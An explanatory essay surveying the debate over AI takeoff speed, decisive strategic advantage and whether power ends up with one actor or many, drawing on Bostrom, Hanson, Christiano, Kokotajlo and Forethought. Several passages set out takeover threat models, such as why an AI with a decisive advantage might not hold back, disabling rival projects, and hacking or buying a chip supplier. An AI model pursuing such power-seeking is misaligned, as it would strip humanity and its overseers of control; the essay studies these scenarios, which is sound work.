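# Takeoff Speed, Decisive Strategic Advantage and Multipolar Outcomes in AI

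## Takeoff, leads and decisive advantage: the basic ideas

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how it would affect the balance of power. One company or state might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up with it or restrain it. Or rivals might stay close enough that power remains divided, roughly as it is among states today.

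If a single actor becomes dominant, its aims, and whether its AI systems follow them, determine what happens to everyone else, possibly permanently. If several actors remain powerful, the dangers look more like those governments already know, such as arms races and failed agreements. The two cases also call for conflicting policies, which a government would find it hard to pursue together. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay on how the transition might end for states, associates a bid for sole dominance with secrecy, acceleration and large investments in military research, and a lasting balance with verification, transparency and treaties.

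### Takeoff and its speeds

Most people who expect a quick takeoff do so because of a feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than people would also be better than them at designing such machines. It could then design a smarter successor, or rewrite parts of itself, and the successor could do the same. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and it is the starting point of the long dispute collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

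The version people discuss now starts from automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers with little or no human labour. A company with such systems can run as many copies as its chips allow, and the copies improve the software they run on. This doesn't necessarily produce an explosion, because good ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and experiments take chips and time no matter how capable the researcher is. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI systems get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

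A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. Writers draw the line in different places, which causes much confusion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, and put those lasting months or years in a middle category. The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers an economic test. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. At growth of about 3% a year, a doubling takes more than two decades, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

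*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same complaint about the word "slow". The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a takeoff of the kind people had been calling slow. In his model, it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. This progress has no sudden jump, but it would still leave a legislature very little time to respond.

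Some of the disagreement may also come from people describing different periods. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of working notes, considers a world in which AI improves gradually, with visible effects, until it crosses some threshold and then improves very fast. In that case, Christiano could be right about the years before the threshold and the advocates of fast takeoff right about the months after it. The notes quote the technologist Eric Drexler, who similarly says that a fast takeoff, if it comes, will probably come when a slow one is already far along. This matters for who holds power, because rivals would already own strong AI systems before the fast part began.

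### What counts as a decisive advantage

Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar, and it's easy to call an advantage decisive when the actor is only much stronger than its rivals.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, supports this point with some recent wars. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed in all three to get the political result it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met most attempts at contact with violence. Mateusz grants that other factors mattered there, including how little anyone stood to gain. The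 examples also address a narrower idea than Bostrom's, because Mateusz asks whether a state could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, and Bostrom's definition has no such condition.

History offers examples on the other side too. In Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spanish owed much to disease, hostage-taking and the local rebels who joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that an AI seeking power would find allies too. No figure exists for how large a gap has to be to be decisive.

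A forecast that somebody will gain a decisive advantage is a weaker claim than a forecast that somebody will rule the world. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage"), Kokotajlo notes that whoever holds the advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try for domination, or might try and fail through bad luck. The standard example is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, which the United States did not use to seek domination. The reading group disagreed about whether that monopoly was a decisive advantage. One side thought a quick attack on Soviet cities could have won the United States world dominance. The other pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

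In a unipolar outcome, a single actor holds decisive power after takeoff, while in a multipolar outcome, several actors have enough power to check each other. Neither term implies much about how pleasant the resulting world would be or how it came about. In one scenario that *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies as multipolar, a state gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up so that all humans have a roughly equal say. The paper has a separate category for existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or disempowered, because the actor that ends up in control might not be human.

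*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper from the think tank RAND, introduces an economic term related to Bostrom's. It distinguishes two regimes. In one, an early lead fades because technology spreads and new capital takes time to put to use. In the other, feedback is strong enough that even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. A decisive economic advantage is a lead of this compounding kind, which the follower finds harder and harder to undo. A companion essay of the same title adds that this differs from simply being ahead, since a country's large lead may be shrinking while a small one may be growing out of reach.

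### Two ways to state a lead

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of the next. Its lead in clock time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, which is four months. Its lead in progress is how much more advanced the leader is now, measured in months of progress at today's rate, which is also four months. As long as everyone progresses at a steady pace, the two numbers are equal and people don't need to specify which one they mean.

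If the leader now automates its research and moves ten times faster for four months, it makes progress that would have taken forty months at the old rate. Meanwhile, the follower only reaches the point where the leader sped up, so the lead in progress grows from four months to forty. If the follower can then speed up in the same way, it will need four months to get to where the leader is at that point, so the lead in clock time is still four months.

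Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a fairly gradual takeoff could give one project control of the world. In a later review, Kokotajlo explained that this argument had confused a lead measured in ideas that only the leader has with a lead measured in years. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If some of the acceleration comes from discoveries that everyone shares, the gap in seconds shrinks. Kokotajlo concluded that something close to the opposite of the original claim was true, at least where many developers contribute to progress.

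Both measures of a lead matter for judging power. The lead in progress measures how far the leader outclasses the follower at a given moment, and Kokotajlo came to suspect that the ability to dominate depends on it. The lead in clock time measures how long the leader has to use that advantage. A lead of forty months' progress that lasts four calendar months is very useful to an actor that can disarm its rivals in a few weeks, but less useful to one that must first build factories.

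### How the debate developed

The argument took its modern shape in late 2008, in a series of blog posts by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They agreed that machines would eventually do most of the thinking, but disagreed about whether takeoff would be local, meaning that one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to what others have published and builds an AI able to reprogram itself.

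Hanson answered with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's team, which publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson explained this by saying that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because better office tools did not improve the team's brains.

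Yudkowsky argued for a local takeoff partly on the grounds that AI projects shared little. Each had its own design, so an improvement to one was of little use to the others and would stay with the project that made it. This was a fair description of the field in 2008, and Yudkowsky allowed that his conclusion would not hold if conditions changed drastically. Hanson thought a local explosion unlikely but was glad that people were working on the possibility. By the time they debated in person in 2011, they had narrowed the dispute to whether the first movers in AI would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had.

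Bostrom's 2014 book supplied most of the subject's vocabulary and argued that a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely. In Grace's reading group, Christiano agreed, especially for a change that took the world by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change was not rapid. A team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

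In 2018 Christiano developed this into a general argument for gradual takeoff. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so weaker AI systems will come first and will already have transformed the world by the time stronger ones arrive. Whoever builds the strongest system will then face rivals with something nearly as good. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but says he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Kokotajlo quotes him as conceding that a major world power might well pull ahead technologically and become able to win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. Christiano's doubts were about whether companies and other small groups could gain such a lead.

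After 2023 the argument turned to competition between companies and between countries. Several companies were by then competing at the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time, released or not), and their executives had begun to cite China as a reason to hurry. According to Mateusz, the race thesis, the view that the United States should try to reach decisive AI first, became prominent in 2024. Two essays did the most to spread it. In one, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the US government would eventually run its own project. In the other, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies seek military superiority through AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits. A US congressional commission on China then recommended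 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Mateusz objects that this case combines several claims that need separate support. AI that confers a decisive advantage may be possible in principle but not within reach soon. Even if it is within reach, the race may not be worth its risks, such as a preemptive strike by a rival who expects to lose. Mateusz also thought the evidence that China seeks world domination through AI was thin, so an American crash programme might create the race it was meant to win. Kokotajlo has since moved toward preventing a race altogether. He and several co-authors wrote "AI 2040", a policy roadmap in which the United States and China are so open about their AI research that neither has to race.

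### Three positions

This history has produced three positions. The first is that a fast takeoff leaves one winner, because the leader completes it before anyone else can respond. The second is that capabilities spread to rivals quickly enough to keep power divided. The third is that one power can come to dominate without a fast takeoff, because an ordinary lead in AI is self-reinforcing.

They disagree on five questions. How far apart are the leading developers now? Does a faster takeoff widen or narrow their leads? How quickly do ideas and models reach rivals? How much can computing power, money, data and talent help a leader stay ahead? And how does a lead in AI turn into military, economic or political power?

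## The case that a fast takeoff leaves one winner

People who expect a single winner compare how long takeoff lasts with how much time separates the leading AI project from the next one. If takeoff is shorter than that gap, the leader finishes takeoff before the runner-up begins it. Bostrom made this comparison in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, and it is still the core of the argument.

### Gaps between projects

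Bostrom estimated how far ahead a leading project typically is by looking at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The slower country took about 49 months to match the first fission bomb, 36 months for the fusion bomb and 60 months for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. It took four months for satellite launches and for intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. Spies and published research often helped the follower. Grace's summary of the chapter says that leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

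Six cases is a small sample, and all of them involved building large physical things. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI. His example was public-key cryptography. British government cryptographers knew its main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics found them in 1976 and 1978. But the academics did not know they had a rival, so the example is weak evidence of how long a determined follower would need to catch up.

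Bostrom also doubted that the gaps between projects could shrink to nothing, however closely the projects watched each other. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that a government with access to a rival's code could simply run it. Others replied that Bostrom hadn't assumed access to the code, that a project might be slow to admit its own approach was losing, and that the rival's code might not suit its hardware.

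### Comparing the gap with the takeoff

Bostrom thought that if takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other started. If it lasted years or decades, several projects would go through it together and none would get an overwhelming lead. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome was possible. Many takeoffs that people now call fast would last months, and Bostrom's reasoning does not guarantee a single winner in those cases.

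A takeoff that lasts longer than the leader's head start can still leave one winner. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. The first nine months bring the AI to the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everybody else does, and the last three take it from there to strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence while the rival's system still depends mainly on human effort to improve. Bostrom thought the leader could use this advantage to disable the competing projects.

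The late acceleration comes from a simple model in which the speed of improvement is effort divided by difficulty:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. After the crossover, most of O comes from the system itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, human effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover takes only 7.5 months, and just before month 18 the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. A rival six months behind on the same curve would have improved less than fourfold by then.

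That illustration assumes that improvements get easier as the system gets smarter. If the difficulty stays constant, growth is only exponential, and the ratio between the leader and a rival six months behind stays the same. Much of the case for one winner therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Bostrom called poorly understood.

### How much progress an explosion could compress

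Researchers have since tried to estimate this for AI systems that improve their own software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automated AI research could keep accelerating even without additional chips. Experiments would still need chips, and training each new generation of AI can take months. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that both require, so Eth and Davidson thought neither obstacle would necessarily stop the acceleration.

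According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimated that, after full automation, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress ten or more. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, counting gains from both chips and software. Forethought credits software with half of recent progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software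 improvements.

The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Three inputs drive the results:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research: doublings of software per doubling of total research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
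| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in thinking because researchers also need chips for experiments and get in each other's way when many work in parallel. Forethought based its estimate partly on a survey of only five researchers. Their answers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question was phrased, and Forethought deliberately set its median lower.

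The returns to research determine whether progress then accelerates. If they are above 1, each doubling of software comes faster than the last, and if they are below 1, progress slows. Forethought began with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, raised it to about 4 to allow for gains in capability, and then cut it to 1.2, mainly because the number of chips would no longer be increasing and easy improvements would run out. After such large corrections in both directions, a median just above 1 is weak evidence that progress would keep accelerating. At the median, progress accelerates only slightly and later slows, so most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up.

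The room for improvement is the most uncertain input. Forethought assumed that the first fully automated researcher would need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then added guesses about how much better than the brain a learning system could be.

Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. The model extrapolates smooth trends without describing how AI would find the improvements. It leaves out radically new approaches to AI, the possibility that current methods stop working, and pauses for safety or legal reasons. It also holds the number of chips constant, which probably makes the estimate too low. In a version where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32%, but that version also uses more optimistic inputs.

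Roughly three years of progress separate GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, from the first ChatGPT. Six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts into 30 million that are much better and think four times as fast. These are large advantages, but an explosion that takes a year is much slower than the takeoff of days or weeks that Bostrom thought would almost certainly leave one winner. The four-month estimates are more relevant if the leading developers are only months apart, since the leader could then gain years of progress before the next project's explosion began.

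### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a leader might become a world government without anyone having planned it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. If developers can make AGI follow instructions reliably, the first project to build it has to decide whose instructions the AGI will follow. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control the systems the AGI builds. If those systems quickly reach superintelligence, the board has a decisive strategic advantage and becomes a world government in practice.

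MacAskill and Hadshar think such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop others from developing superintelligence. It could also choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models.

For this outcome to be likely, the explosion has to be fast, last long enough to produce very capable systems, and be concentrated, meaning that the project can carry it out without relying on outsiders. A software-driven explosion helps with the last condition because it doesn't need new chip factories. But if the project needs other companies' chips, electricity or machinery before it can turn its AI into armies and industry, those companies and their governments have time to bargain.

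Governments could also intervene. A government can monitor a company on its territory and take it over, so MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company the least likely to end up ruling. Other countries could threaten a leading state with war, or withhold chipmaking parts, until it shared its models. MacAskill and Hadshar present the argument as unfinished and give no probability. They claim only that present evidence can't rule out an explosion that meets all three conditions.

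### Why an AI might not hold back

Bostrom accepted that human organisations might hold back, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly, but doubted that an AI system with the same advantage would.

Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI might take such bets if doubling its resources were always twice as good for its goals. People also follow moral rules and social roles that forbid some actions regardless of the payoff, and an AI might not. Leaders hesitate because revolutions often turn out differently than their instigators promised, but a superintelligence might predict the results better.

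Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the other 25, and so on. Everyone in the group therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI with unified goals does not have this problem. Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have had terrible consequences even for a country with a nuclear monopoly. A leader that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons, would face much milder consequences.

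The argument about cost also applies to human leaders who have superintelligent AI. The other arguments depend on the AI's goals and on whether it acts as one agent. Grace pointed out that a very capable AI need not be a single strategic actor, because its developer might sell copies to many customers who use them for conflicting purposes.

### The national version

In 2024, Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 as its main comparison. The American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

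Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would equal more than 20 years of ordinary progress, about the same lead the coalition had. He thought a lead of one to three years could be decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. Such a lead might even overcome nuclear deterrence, if better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner considered limits such as scarce chips for experiments and found none that would definitely slow the explosion.

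The comparison works better for a lead of years than for a lead of months. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its forces, whereas a country a few months ahead in AI may have little more than designs. Aschenbrenner's answer was that superhuman hacking and a limited number of drones might be enough. He also thought the United States could lose its lead if American companies failed to improve their security, because China could steal their methods or trained models and start its own intelligence explosion.

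### Outpacing everyone else combined

Critics object that to take over the world, a project has to outpace all its rivals together, including any coalition they form against it, and not just the nearest one. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson argued that a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources would have to become better at innovation or theft than the entire rest of the world, which he compared to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. He credited progress to many small improvements, along with better hardware, and thought that big new designs had mattered only modestly.

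In Grace's reading group, one participant replied that a project doesn't need most of the world's output, only control of some crucial part of it, such as the armed forces. Christiano answered that even a project that became 1,000 times more productive would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world.

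Automated research makes the objection weaker than when Hanson raised it, at least for progress in AI. Suppose a leader produces a fifth of all improvements in AI software. If automation makes it eight times as productive, which is Forethought's median, it produces twice as much as everyone else combined. If automation only doubles its output, the others still produce twice as much. And if the others have nearly equal AI systems, they speed up too, and the leader may never outproduce them combined. So the reply to Hanson works only if the leader automates its research well before its rivals do.

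In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that engineers who took apart a superintelligence's products to copy them would still work at human speed, so each product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI to help them, but conceded that this might not be enough in a takeoff as fast as the one in "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. At that speed, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

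Forethought's rough calculation gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median. Even then, Davidson expected followers to obtain similar AI once the explosion ended, possibly while the leader was still building its robots and factories. The leader might also need ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the gains, or wait and make a deal with the follower. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could get around such a company by buying it, hacking it or hiring away its staff.

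## The case that capabilities spread and power stays divided

Power could stay divided even if AI improves very quickly, as long as several developers' systems improve almost as quickly as the leader's. Hanson and Christiano both expect this. Hanson thinks progress consists of too many small discoveries for one project to make them all, and Christiano thinks whoever builds the strongest system will face rivals with slightly weaker ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that even a very capable AI system changes little until organisations learn to use it, which they think takes decades.

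### Many small innovations

When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. A system that does well across many tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To innovate faster than the rest of the world, a project would need much better versions of that many modules. He thought this was far too much work for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets.

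Software developers usually sell access to their improvements. The revenue pays for more research, and the buyers build on what they bought. A project that keeps its discoveries secret stops others from using them but gives up the revenue. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but this helps everyone else too. Hanson drew an analogy with industry, which took thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming and would involve iron and coal might have wrongly pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it. Hanson compared the idea of one all-powerful project to that mistake.

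Hanson sees the same pattern in companies. In a conversation with the foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), he said a new idea can let a company win its industry but not outcompete every company in the world. Google's software gave it a large advantage over its competitors, but that advantage was small compared with the world economy.

All this depends on whether AI progress is "lumpy", meaning that a few big discoveries account for most of it. A team that made a big enough discovery could jump far ahead. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence of lumpiness, because it learned the board game Go without using any accumulated human knowledge of the game and still played better than its predecessors. Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, another post on the blog, that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how common big earthquakes are. Two big discoveries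 in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. If it is, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations, after adjusting for how often papers in each field cite one another, and Hanson expected machine learning to have it too. But he acknowledged that citations might depend on how a discovery ranks within its field rather than on how big it is, in which case lumpy and smooth fields would have the same distribution.

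Hanson accepts that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans were big lumps. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation*, he also writes that innovation is smooth on the largest scales but that improvements in how people innovate have been very lumpy. Automated AI research would be an improvement of that kind, so Hanson can't use the usual smoothness of innovation to rule out a lump there. A sudden change can still reach many actors, as industry did.

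In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) wrote that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve many abilities at once and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. A technology that combines all three features should be rarer still. He gave much less than a 1% chance to a scenario in which one AI system grows this way and turns against people. That scenario also assumes that the AI's goals change radically and that its owners don't notice, so the figure is not his estimate of the chance that one developer becomes dominant.

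Hanson's picture of thousands of separate modules now looks much less plausible. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Developers have since found that one general training method can improve a model's performance on many tasks at once. But this doesn't show that one project will win. Several companies use similar methods, so a discovery at one is more useful to the others than it would have been in 2008, when each AI project had its own design.

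### Rivals that are almost as good

Christiano's argument assumes only that a slightly worse AI system comes before a very powerful one and is nearly as useful. It doesn't require thousands of modules. Suppose a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world, because they would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. The leader would then face a world that already had powerful AI.

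In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a discussion of Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky objected that a system with nearly all the right ideas may have almost none of the effect of a system with all of them. A year before Bitcoin, there was no digital currency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transaction volume. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each fission triggers an average of 0.999 further fissions, and grows if it triggers 1.001. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. Even Hanson finds a sudden gain plausible for software copies of human brains, because a copy that almost works isn't very useful.

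They also disagreed about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar, but only humans build power stations, which might mean that a small improvement in design can produce a huge jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows such jumps are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

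A threshold makes the leader dominant only if its rivals take a long time to cross it. A reactor with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 needs only a small improvement for its chain reaction to start growing. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest if growth beyond the threshold is extremely fast, or if the last improvement is hard to find.

### Trade and coalitions

Christiano and Kokotajlo argued about whether a leader could pull ahead by hoarding its discoveries. Christiano said that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more inventions, so a hoarder would fall behind competitors that sell theirs. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support an unprofitable project for years, as Google's parent company had done with the AI laboratory DeepMind. But he came to see that if AI made the economy grow very fast, investors who could afford the leading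 project one year might be too poor to keep up a few years later.

A developer can also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google profits from its search engine without publishing the algorithms. This weakens the link that Hanson and Christiano draw between making money and spreading technology. Customers still benefit, and may use the AI in their own research, but the seller can restrict what they do with it.

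Rivals could also unite against the leader. Christiano expected such a coalition to look much like the world economy, with many companies trading. Kokotajlo thought a group that large could not keep secrets from the leader, while the leader could keep secrets from the group. He also noted that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could unite against the strongest, but usually don't. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength instead, which would still be a multipolar outcome.

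This argument about money makes it easier to understand Christiano's concession that a major state could pull ahead and win a war. A company with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, so Christiano thought it would be more like a coalition of states than a project. But a government doesn't need customers. Kokotajlo pointed out that it could tax an economy growing because of publicly available AI and spend the money on a project that shares nothing.

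In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo added that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using its AI to take over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, rather than by fighting it. He guessed, without giving a calculation, that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

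### How fast earlier technologies spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies over the last two centuries. Their data covered 166 countries and technologies in fields including transport, telecommunications, electricity and steelmaking. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

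The economists inferred the dates from how the use of each technology grew. In their model, use rises quickly at first, because each new version of the technology adds a lot when there are few others, and then more slowly. A country where use is still rising steeply long after the invention probably started late. A country that started early but uses little of the technology has a curve with the same shape as those of other early adopters, but at a lower level. This let them separate late adoption from light use.

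Individual cases vary widely around the average. In a 2008 draft, which put the average at 47 years, Comin and Hobijn found a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance, and differences between countries only 18%. Newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers.

More recent estimates show the same trend. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Technologies arrived sooner, but developing economies used them only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. That gap had widened over time for older technologies but showed signs of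 closing for the newest.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But the countries that ranked high in one technology tended to rank high in the others. Individual technologies can therefore spread widely while the same countries stay ahead.

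These averages include many poor countries, and countries that bought a technology rather than developing it. For AI, the question is how soon the leader's strongest rival catches up, so Bostrom's six Cold War cases are a closer comparison. In those cases, the second country followed the first by between one and 60 months, with an average of about 26. The gaps did not steadily shrink, and the longest was also the most recent. The United States deployed multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1975.

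The gaps were shortest where both countries already had large programmes under way, and neither had to wait for the other's rocket technology to reach it. This lends some support to the diffusion view, because several AI developers are also working on similar systems at the same time. Nuclear weapons show that power can be divided even when a technology hardly spreads. Only nine states have them some eight decades after the first test, but the American monopoly ended in 1949.

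### Organisations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but gradually. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, innovation in products that use them, and diffusion of those products among people and businesses. Different factors limit the speed of each. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, training a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to rely on the tool is diffusion.

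They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, and in 2025 they rejected fast takeoff altogether. They described this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. If they are right, a developer with a much better model does not quickly become much more powerful, because companies, armies and ministries have to reorganise to use it. That gives rivals time to get similar models.

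Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. Even with rapid progress, the three authors expect AI's effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change, and they expect very capable models to remain widely available.

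Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They don't treat this delay as fixed, and ask whether computer simulations or new regulations could make testing faster. But if a society can remove such obstacles, one country might remove them sooner than another. A government that fears losing a war might also accept risks that a drug regulator would not.

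Yudkowsky agrees that bureaucracy slows the use of AI, but for that reason he expected weaker AI systems to have little effect on the economy until one arrived that could bypass the institutions in its way. He noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the delay came afterwards. His argument makes it harder to combine Christiano's argument with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If organisations adopt AI slowly, weaker systems may not have transformed the world by the time a much stronger one appears. Rivals might still own those weaker systems and use them for research or defence, but they would have had less time to turn them into industrial or military strength.

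### A secretive, automated project

Technologies have usually spread because people changed jobs, companies sold machines that others could study, and researchers published their results. Automated AI research could weaken all three. AI systems that do research don't resign and join a competitor, and a company can keep its best model for internal use and stop publishing. Kokotajlo argued that spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from a whole economy, while a leading AI project might keep its ideas inside one company for a few months or years.

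Spies would also have AI to help them, and software is easier to copy than a factory. But recruiting an informant or getting an agent promoted takes time, and Kokotajlo doubted that such work would speed up as much as AI research. Rivals that fail to copy the leader could still try to sabotage it.

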